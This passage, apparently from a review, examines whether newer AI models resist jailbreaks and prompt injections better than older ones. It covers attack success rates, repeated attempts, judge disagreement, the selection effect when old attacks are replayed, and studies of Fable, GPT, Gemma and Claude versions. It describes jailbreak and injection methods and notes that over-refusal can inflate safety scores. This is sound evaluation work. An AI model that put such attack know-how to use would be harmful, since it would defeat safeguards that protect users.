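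The last two rows show how empty replies affect the scores. Fable 5 returned nothing to nearly half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Without those attempts, its advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search almost disappears. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted tree search mostly by declining to engage. An empty reply could also come from a filter, or from the commercial gateway Franco used to reach the models, so it isn't necessarily something the model learned. Under persuasion, leaving out the empty replies hardly changes the result, and Fable 5.1 remains about fourteen times as vulnerable as Fable 5. Fewer empty replies therefore explain some of the deterioration under tree search but very little of it under persuasion.

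The three models also had different weak points. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests. Attacks on it succeeded in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those involving the development of software exploits, while the rates for both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst where the attacker could give a plausible professional reason, with attacks succeeding in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

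In the child safety category, the combined number of confirmed successes for tree search and persuasion barely changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, going from 77 to 75. Tree search's success rate nearly halved, from 10.2% to 5.5%, which Franco presents as evidence that targeted repairs work. But confirmed successes for persuasion rose from 1 to 34, offsetting nearly all of that improvement.

### Judges and attackers in Franco's study

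The five judges were models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, so none came from Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% of the replies it judged as harmful, while the other four ranged from 58.3% to 66.5%. Since a confirmed jailbreak requires four votes, all four of the other judges usually had to label a reply harmful.

Fable 5 was the safest however many votes Franco required. Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the most vulnerable when three or more were required. Requiring all five votes widened the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 to a factor of five (4.11% against 0.82%), which suggests that lenient judging did not create the gap. Franco read a small sample of the judges' labels and found no systematic errors, but no person has checked them on a large scale.

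Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with the same judges but a newer attacking model from the same Qwen family. If the newer attacker writes better prompts, Fable 5.1 will look weaker than it is. For the tree search, Franco also changed the model that scores replies and steers the search. The judges saw only replies that this scorer had flagged, so changing it can change how many successes get counted.

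Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't explain all of the change. A better attacker should raise all the rates by similar amounts, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for tree search. A better attacker also shouldn't make the model look safer anywhere, but tree search worked less well on child safety. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and origin. Franco still treats only the direction of the change as established, not its size.

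The first reason is weaker than it looks. Better writing by the attacker could help one-shot persuasion much more than tree search, because one-shot persuasion depends on a single message, while tree search lets a clumsy attacker try again. Franco also describes the gap under tree search, once empty replies are excluded, as "exactly zero", but the study's results are 9.74% and 12.07%. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would answer the question, but Franco has not done this.

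The study's only comparison between successive versions of one model, Fable 5 against Fable 5.1, used a different attacker for each version. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same attacker, but it shows an improvement, and the two models belong to different product lines. The drop in resistance to persuasion is large enough to take seriously, but the test needs to be repeated with a constant attacker.

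### Earlier updates to GPT and Llama

Uneven results were visible well before these models. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, a study that first circulated in 2023, tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen with three automated jailbreak programs. The starting point was a public set of forbidden questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model rejected a question asked plainly and how often it rejected the same question inside a jailbreak. They call the relative difference the performance drop rate:

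drop = (plain rejection rate − rejection rate under attack) ÷ plain rejection rate

Some versions of GPT-4 had small drops in rejection rate because they rejected relatively few questions even when these were asked plainly, so a small drop does not always mean a model is safe.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, and the January 2024 version that followed was weaker. GPT-4's January 2024 version had the highest rejection rate against all three attack programs, but its April 2024 successor had the lowest rate of any version against one of them. But GPT-4o's November 2024 version resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier versions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention jailbreaks were getting that year.

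Liu and colleagues based their main conclusion, that updates don't consistently improve robustness, partly on jailbreak tests. They also tested whether small changes in wording made the models misclassify sentences, and whether false answers misled them. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the other GPT-3.5 versions but did worst at classification. On one test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, it got 18.9% right even without an attack, compared with 87.4% for its predecessor, partly because it often didn't follow the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures had damaged other abilities. Such damage would be a drawback of safety work, but not an increase in harmful outputs.

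The Llama results are harder to use. Among the smallest models, Llama 2 had the highest rejection rate against all three attacks, and Llama 3 had the lowest against two of them. But every version rejected nearly all the plain questions, even the first Llama, which Meta released without training it to refuse. That model probably failed to answer the questions, and the judge counted these failures as rejections. If so, a later version that understands questions better would score worse even if it refused just as often.

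### Lower scores for teenagers in October 2026

Developers' own results sometimes get worse too, as the GPT-5.5 Instant card showed for sexual content. A larger drop followed in October 2026, when two new models replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT's main chat. Their system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests for users under 18, which OpenAI first published in August.

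One of these tests covers emotional reliance, roughly whether the model lets a teenager become too dependent on it. In *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reports that the score fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, the version free users get. It also reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

On its sets of difficult prompts, OpenAI's main score is the share of replies that do not break its policies. If the score for emotional reliance works the same way, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test is very small, because a rise of this size would be statistically significant by the usual standard with about 30 independent prompts per model. The news report singles out the most striking of several scores, which calls for a stricter standard,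 but with about 65 prompts per model the rise would be three standard errors.

OpenAI builds its difficult sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, which favors newer models. A lower score is therefore stronger evidence that a newer model got worse than a higher score would be that it improved. It is less clear whether OpenAI chose the under-18 prompts this way. The scores may also be out of date, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further addendum on GPT-6 Luna dated October 29.

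An outside test of ChatGPT's new mode for teenagers, which OpenAI announced in August, also had mixed results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play, but some other protections failed and a few got worse. The new mode is a change to the product, not a new version of the model, so the result is weak evidence about retraining. But it shows that a release advertised as safer can be less safe in some respects.

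### How supporters of red-teaming can reply

Many of these reversals appeared when a model began to refuse less. GPT-4o gave a default refusal in 62.8% of the ratings that Ford and colleagues collected, and GPT-5 in 0.4%. Among the remaining ratings, the share indicating any harm fell from 51.8% to 26.7%. GPT-5 did worse on the prompts with images, which GPT-4o had refused especially often. One interpretation is that OpenAI replaced a model that declined most of the difficult requests with one that usually found a harmless way to answer them, and some of the new answers were mildly harmful.

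This explanation holds for GPT but not for Claude, whose rate still rose from 12.2% to 19.4% when default refusals are excluded. Qwen's improvement disappears under the same calculation, with a rate of 56.1% before and 56.5% after, so the newer model did better only because it refused more often. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates to a higher number of refusals than any other model in both generations, but their counts show far more refusals for GPT-4o and both Qwen models.

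However, the percentages that leave out refusals describe different sets of prompts, because GPT-5 answered many prompts that GPT-4o had refused. Greater general helpfulness also doesn't make a harmful answer any less harmful to the person who receives it. The overall rate measures how often an attack produces harm, and the breakdown shows why that rate changed.

Developers' policies also change between versions. In one of the sample prompts that Ford and colleagues publish, a user asks the model to turn a misleading political meme into a paragraph that will win over a friend. A developer might forbid this one year and allow it the next, and raters using a general scale of harm would then mark the new model down for following its rules. Such a change could explain many "mildly harmful" ratings, but hardly Franco's results on psychological manipulation, where at least four judges from different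 companies found the replies harmful.

A change in the attacker between rounds could also explain the results, and for Fable 5.1 it is the most important explanation not yet ruled out. It does not explain Ford and colleagues' results, because they used the same prompts in both rounds.

Finally, a model can get worse in one area while improving overall. In the October card, according to Wallstreetcn, both new models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attacks OpenAI allowed. They scored slightly below the September versions of GPT-6, but the difference was within the margin of error. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published tests of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious,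 but still had trouble with less clear cases, such as role play or creative writing about suicide. The Transluce tests are the best evidence that progress can be both uneven and substantial, and they cover far more releases than any of the studies that found reversals.

Supporters of red-teaming can therefore defend a long-term improvement more easily than the claim that each release is better protected than the last. Whether a release counts as an improvement can depend entirely on the mix of requests tested. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, the success rate in Franco's cybersecurity category fell from 9.24% to 1.17%, one of the largest improvements in the study, while the rate across all ten categories rose from 5.76% to 8.19%.

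## The case that most published comparisons cannot answer the question

Most of the evidence on both sides so far consists of attack success rates (ASRs) for different models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft doubt that such rates can usually support the conclusions people draw from them, because two rates often measure different things, or measure the same thing badly. Most of their examples compare jailbreaking methods, but the same reasoning applies to two versions of one model.

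*Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop paper that preceded it, was stricter and stated that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every comparison in a system card. The later paper accepts comparisons that meet two conditions.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical clinical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of the others. These figures describe the people in the trial. Whether the treatment would help other patients has to be inferred, and whether it is the better treatment is a further judgement that also depends on side effects and cost.

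Suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years in the group on the new treatment and after three years in the group on the standard one. The comparison would unfairly favor the new treatment, because some patients die in the third year whatever they take. Enrolling more patients would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

An ASR is an estimate in the same way as a survival rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call the quantity behind it the attack success probability, and say that testers must specify three things to define it:

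- a success criterion, which determines whether a reply to a given request counts as harmful;
- a distribution of attack goals, meaning the things attackers want and how common each of them is;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, information and resources.

Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. They can't apply the criterion perfectly or test every goal, so they use a judge and a limited set of prompts.

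Two rates have conceptual coherence if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing, and measurement validity if each rate accurately estimates its own quantity. A precise definition does not guarantee either property. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure this exactly, but it has nothing to do with safety.

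Chouldechova and colleagues found a validity problem in a large evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues. The evaluation included ten prompts about political activities that were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy, and reported an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the prompts against the policy, only one clearly asked for something forbidden. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something. If a later version refused all ten, its attack success rate on them would fall to zero, but part of that apparent gain in safety would be over-refusal. A judge that makes different mistakes on different versions can also make them appear to differ in safety when they don't.

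### One attempt and many

The number of attempts is the clearest example of a failure of conceptual coherence. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their own method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It succeeded on 89% of requests, while an established method that adds specially optimized text to the prompt succeeded on 31%.

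The established method got one reply per request. The new one got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. Over 392 independent attempts, even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The 89% and 31% success rates are therefore not directly comparable, because they are based on different numbers of attempts per request.

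To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single reply from the 13-billion-parameter model stayed at around 20% under nearly every setting, but the rate climbed as the settings became more random when they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies was harmful. Both calculations used the same model, requests and judge.

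The two rates diverge because the average does not reflect how successes are spread across requests. More random settings made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt. But they also gave requests that had almost never worked a small chance of success on each attempt, and therefore a larger chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

This effect can reverse a comparison between versions. Take two invented versions of a model and 100 harmful requests.

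| | Success rate, one attempt | At least one success in 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Version N: 20 requests always work, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| Version N+1: every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 63% |

The new version is ten times safer when a user asks once, but about three times more vulnerable when a user keeps trying. A developer could truthfully publish either row of figures on its own.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that repeating requests at ordinary settings greatly increased the share that succeeded at least once. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests produced at least one reply that the strictest of three automatic judging methods counted as a success. The figure was about 42% in an informal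 check by hand.

The effect of repeated attempts is also large in commercial models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injection attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and above 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, presumably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios. So nobody can reliably convert a published one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate with a formula, and the developer has to measure both.

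### What must stay fixed between versions

To compare version N with version N+1, a developer needs the same success criterion, applied by a judge whose errors don't depend on the version. The developer should also hold constant the mix of harms, the difficulty of the requests, the attacker's skill, tools, time and number of attempts, and the model's settings, task and any external safeguards.

The same model can have very different results under different test conditions. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

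Using identical prompts is neither enough nor always necessary for a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that runs the same benchmark on two versions without knowing that the developers trained the newer one on it, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both sets follow the same definition of toxicity. Likewise, fresh red-teaming can produce comparable rates from entirely different prompts, as long as the attackers have the same goals and resources.

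Several of the comparisons described earlier look different when sorted by what the researchers held constant.

| Versions compared | Kept the same | Changed or not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's original and final classifiers | Definition of injury, task, pool of attackers | Nothing apparent |
| Llama 2 before and after several rounds | Unit of measurement (successes per person-hour) | Who attacked, and which harms they looked for |
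| GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Ford and colleagues' study | Prompts, rating scale, one attempt per prompt | Raters |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Franco's study | Requests, final judges, number of attempts | Attacking model, and the model steering the tree search |

Only Redwood's comparison clearly meets both conditions. Ford and colleagues' study is conceptually coherent, but its validity is doubtful. Franco's two rates estimate success under different circumstances.

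Developers can publish better comparisons with little extra effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports both versions' results on a Gray Swan test. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 allows only one attempt, and the attacks may have been different too, so the rise from 4.7% to 5.5% doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more vulnerable between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

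Such details are often missing. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt injection rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score in its card for GPT-5.5. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

### How loosely red-teaming exercises are specified

Incomplete reporting is an old problem in red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what a report should contain. Some exercises targeted a specific danger, such as risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two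 companies mentioned red-teaming lasting six or seven months before release.

Those differences affected what the attackers found. People with little time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. All six exercises uncovered problems. But there was no standard way to report whether the repairs had worked, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a risk adequately. They proposed a list of questions for future exercises, starting with which version of the model is under test and including what instructions the attackers received.

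Two years later, Feffer and a partly different team measured how much those instructions matter (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). They first reviewed 228 works on red-teaming and identified thirteen ways the instructions and the exercises around them differed. Some instructions only told people to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to more than 500 words.

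The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and AISI. They used a language model to rewrite each set for three domains of risk: physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, which includes the loss of intellectual property. Each domain had versions at three levels of detail, which named the whole domain, a narrower type of harm within it, or that type plus one specific example. This produced 45 sets.

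The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them against five target models with openly available weights. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

A regression then separated the effect of the instructions from that of the target model. A typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. Both effects are modest in absolute terms. They would raise the study's overall success rate of about 17% to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively.

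Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7%) than when they did not (14.4%), and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). These two results are less certain, because the sets of original instructions that included examples or definitions also differed from the others in other ways.

Two of the targets were versions 0.1 and 0.3 of the same small Mistral model, so the results also contain a comparison between versions. The table gives the older version's success rate first, then the newer one's.

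| Domain | Whole domain named | Narrower type named | Specific example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 23.8% → 18.3% | 13.8% → 23.7% | 9.7% → 17.6% |
| Physical | 14.3% → 20.9% | 18.6% → 12.1% | 14.3% → 15.8% |
| Psychological | 29.5% → 21.9% | 20.0% → 14.9% | 33.2% → 22.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three or four points, so some of the changes could be due to chance. On psychological harm, the newer version did better however detailed the instructions were. On harm to autonomy, it did better when the instructions named the whole domain and clearly worse when they were more specific. Someone testing only for autonomy could therefore have reported either an improvement or a decline in safety, depending on one phrase in the instructions.

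The autonomy results are consistent with each other. An attacker told to look for any harm to autonomy will try different requests from one told to look for copyright violations, and the newer version may be better at resisting some requests and worse at resisting others. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the distribution of goals has changed. The experiment used language models as attackers, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

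### Wrong, or only unproven?

A flawed comparison can still reach a true conclusion. Huang's method may be more effective, and a fairer test could give the established attack 392 tries as well. Chouldechova and colleagues claim only that the published figures don't establish that Huang's method is better. They add that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the original researchers kept very detailed records, which is why they ran new experiments.

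Some mismatched comparisons are still informative because we know which way the mismatch biases the result. Extra attempts, for example, can only help an attacker. If everything else is equal and the old version fails 10% of the time on one attempt while the new version fails 5% of the time over ten, the new version is harder to break, even though the two percentages measure different things. The 2024 paper's general warning against comparing rates is too broad because it doesn't allow for such cases.

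Supporters of red-teaming can also reply that its purpose is to find faults, not to estimate rates, and that one harmful output is enough to prove that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt such work from their criticism. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues also supports the argument, since red-teaming in all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the argument does not justify the percentages in system cards, because a developer's claim that the next version produces fewer harmful outputs is about rates and needs evidence about rates.

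A better defence of the published figures is that a crude measure can reveal a large change. Feffer and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they added a leading commercial model to their five targets, the estimated variance between models rose from 0.074 to 3.035, so a typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by almost six. The effects of the instructions kept the same direction. Differences in wording could not obscure a gap that wide, but they matter much more when the models are similar, as successive versions often are.

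The size of the fall needed to show that a newer version is less harmful depends on what else may have differed between the tests. For Opus 4.5, going from one attempt to 100 raised the attack success rate thirteenfold, so even a tenfold fall between versions is weak evidence of improvement if nobody reports the number of attempts. If the attempts, attacker and safeguards are the same and only the wording of the instructions differs, a tenfold fall is very hard to attribute to the wording.

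Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a range of attempt limits instead of just one. This would give a curve for each version. If the new version's curve is lower throughout, it does better however many attempts are allowed. If the curves cross, as they would for the two invented versions, the developer has to say whether the claimed improvement is for people who ask once or for attackers who keep trying.

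## Whether fixing known attacks protects against new ones

Supporters of red-teaming expect a fix to protect against more than the attacks that prompted it, because many attacks may exploit the same weakness. Sceptics suspect that developers mostly teach the model to recognize old attacks. Replaying old attacks on a new version doesn't settle the disagreement. They usually fail more often than before, but they would do so even if the developer had fixed nothing, partly because some first succeeded by luck and partly because they suit the version on which red-teamers found them.

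### Lucky successes

A language model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Suppose that prompt *i* produces a harmful output with probability *pᵢ*, and that red-teamers try every prompt once and keep the ones that succeed. Each prompt has a chance *pᵢ* of entering the collection, and the same chance *pᵢ* of succeeding again when somebody reruns it on the unchanged model. The expected success rate on the rerun is

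E[*p*²] ÷ E[*p*]

where E stands for the average over all the prompts that the red-teamers tried.

Suppose red-teamers try 1,000 prompts once each, of which 900 work 2% of the time and 100 work 50% of the time. They can expect 18 successes from the first group and 50 from the second, so they keep the 68 prompts that worked. When they rerun these, they can expect about 0.4 successes from the 18 and 25 from the 50. The success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 37%, even though the model hasn't changed. This is the selection effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A developer who retrains the model between the two runs could easily attribute the whole fall to the retraining.

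The size of the effect depends on how much the probability of success varies from prompt to prompt. If every prompt either always works or never does, the rerun rate is 100% and there is no effect. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes uncertainty about this probability with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under that model, a prompt that has succeeded once has an expected success rate of (α + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1) on the next try. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the rerun rate is 55%. With α = 1 and β = 9, they lie closer together, and the rerun rate is 18%. Both sets of prompts have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% in the first round, so the developer can't work out the size of the effect from the ASR and has to do the rerun.

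Keeping only prompts that succeed three times out of three would raise these rerun rates to 78% and 31%, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The judge's mistakes add to the effect. When the judge wrongly labels a harmless reply as harmful, the prompt enters the collection as a success, and the judge may well label the next reply correctly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition, run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The researchers selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them on every model, and many failed on the model they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, so up to half of a developer's successful attacks could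 fail on a second run even if the developer had fixed nothing.

This affects how to interpret the 90% rejection rate that Meta reported for Llama 2. If half of the old prompts would have failed when rerun on the old model, the next candidate cut their success rate from 50% to 10%, not from 100% to 10%. Luck may also explain part of Phi-3's 75% drop.

### Attacks that suit one version

Rerunning the old version removes the luck but leaves the new version with another advantage. The collection consists of prompts that exploit the old version's weak points, and the new version may have different ones. If *qᵢ* is the probability that prompt *i* works on the new version, the expected success rate there is

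E[*pq*] ÷ E[*p*]

Suppose the new version is exactly as vulnerable as the old one in the example above. It too has 100 prompts that work half the time and 900 that work 2% of the time, but how often a prompt works on the new version is unrelated to how often it worked on the old one.

| The 68 kept prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Old version, when the red-teamers collected them | 100% |
| Old version, rerun | 37% |
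| New version, equally vulnerable | 6.8% |

Even a developer who reruns both versions would find a more than fivefold improvement that does not exist. Both versions would give 6.8% on the full set of 1,000 original prompts.

### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested both fresh and replayed attacks on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automatic program evolved jailbreaks against each of four generations. It started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection, and altered and recombined them over 200 rounds in batches of 50. The program sorted the results into a grid of 288 cells by general strategy, form of disguise and category of harm, and kept only the best attack in each cell so that the final archive was varied.

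A small Llama model judged the replies. An attack counted as a success only if the reply was harmful and not a refusal, a stricter rule than in the first version of the study. The ASR is the share of archive entries that succeeded, so it is much higher than a rate per attempt would be. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

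| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| ASR, fresh attacks (average of three searches) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between searches (points) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| ASR, HarmBench requests without any evolution | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

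Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least. Every search against Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and the plain requests also worked best on Gemma 3. With three searches per model, though, even complete separation would arise by chance one time in ten, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. Mitra suspects the deterioration came from adding image input, which Gemma 3 was the first to have, but can't rule out changes in the training data or the safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images but was less vulnerable.

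Mitra then replayed each archive on the other three generations, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks succeeded. On Gemma 3, attacks from the other generations' archives succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A developer who replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall by about two thirds, from 19.0% to less than 7%, even though Gemma 3 was the only release that got worse. Fresh attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time.

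Success rates fell just as sharply when Mitra replayed attacks on older models. The attacks found on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 itself and at most 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1. Google had released Gemma 1 the year before, so it can't have fixed weaknesses in Gemma 1 that Mitra only later found in Gemma 3. A lower success rate on replay therefore doesn't prove that a developer fixed the weaknesses. Mitra applies the same reasoning to Gemma 4, where replayed attacks succeeded least often (1.4% to 2.8%), and now calls that result "weaker evidence of generalizing safety gains" than the first version of the study suggested.

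On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks were less effective than the plain HarmBench requests. The comparison is rough, because the archives contain a different mix of harms and many of their entries use disguised text that can confuse a model. But it suggests that most of what the program found against one generation was useless against another.

Gemma's weak points moved between versions. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 70.4% of the time against Gemma 1 and 1.9% of the time against Gemma 4, while the success rate for misinformation attacks rose from 7.4% to 52.8%. A test set built from Gemma 1's failures would contain mostly cybercrime prompts and would make Gemma 4 look nearly perfect.

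The four generations differ in size and design. Two updates of the same commercial model are probably more alike, so more of the old attacks should carry over and replaying them should give less misleading results. Mitra's figures show how misleading replay can be, but they don't measure how misleading it usually is.

### When attacks carry over

In Gray Swan's competition, attacks transferred between models much more easily. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Almost no attacks that had broken other models worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did. Dziemian and colleagues also found one template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They add that contestants could see what worked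 on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer without being adapted.

These results support the premise that many attacks exploit the same weakness, and they suggest a better way to test whether retraining has fixed a model's faults. If retraining removes some faults and adds none, the old version's attacks will often fail on the new version, but attacks found on the new version will still work on the old one. Redwood's injury classifier fits this pattern, since most attacks that got past the final version also got past the earlier ones. The Gemma generations do not, because few attacks carried over in either direction. A developer can check for this pattern with little effort by running each version's attacks on the other.

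The attacks must also be difficult enough. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from weaker models, and a more robust model will resist many of them even if nobody has repaired it. A new version's success against easy attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the harder ones that remain.

### OpenAI's tests of known and new attacks

OpenAI's results for prompt injection show how much a known set of attacks can leave out. The GPT-5.6 system card includes two prompt injection tests. One uses known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The other uses improved attacks, in largely the same format, against web search and function calls.

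| Model | Known attacks on connectors resisted | Stronger attacks on search and function calls resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.2 had almost solved the first test but failed more than four times in ten on the second. Scores on the first test rose to 100% and scores on the second kept rising, so progress on the known attacks came with some progress on the stronger ones. That progress was slower, and nobody could have predicted its size from the first test's scores. GPT-5.5's perfect score did not mean that it was secure. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automatic attacker, could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI dropped both tests when it released GPT-6 Astra because recent models had saturated them.

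OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate of one class of attack, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI measured robustness in scenarios it had kept out of training, so the model had learned more than how to resist specific old prompts. But the attacks in these tests came from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data. The jailbreak tests of Astra are better evidence of protection against new attacks, because the attackers in those tests had played no part in Astra's training.

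The selection effect is harder to judge in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the sets of difficult conversations used for many of the safety scores in its system cards. OpenAI introduced them because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests, and built them around cases that its "existing models" handled badly. The table shows the share of unacceptable replies, converted from the scores in the GPT-5.6 card. The last column is a simple average of all eight categories.

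| Model | Hate | Self-harm | Gore | Average of eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 7.4% | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 1.3% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8% | 5.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate fell in every category except extremism, where it was already zero. After GPT-5.4, the average rose again. If the difficult cases came mostly from GPT-5.1 and its predecessors, the selection effect would produce this pattern, because GPT-5.2 would have a lower rate just from having different weak points, and later versions would get no further benefit. A real improvement in GPT-5.2 would also produce it. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by publishing which model each case came from.

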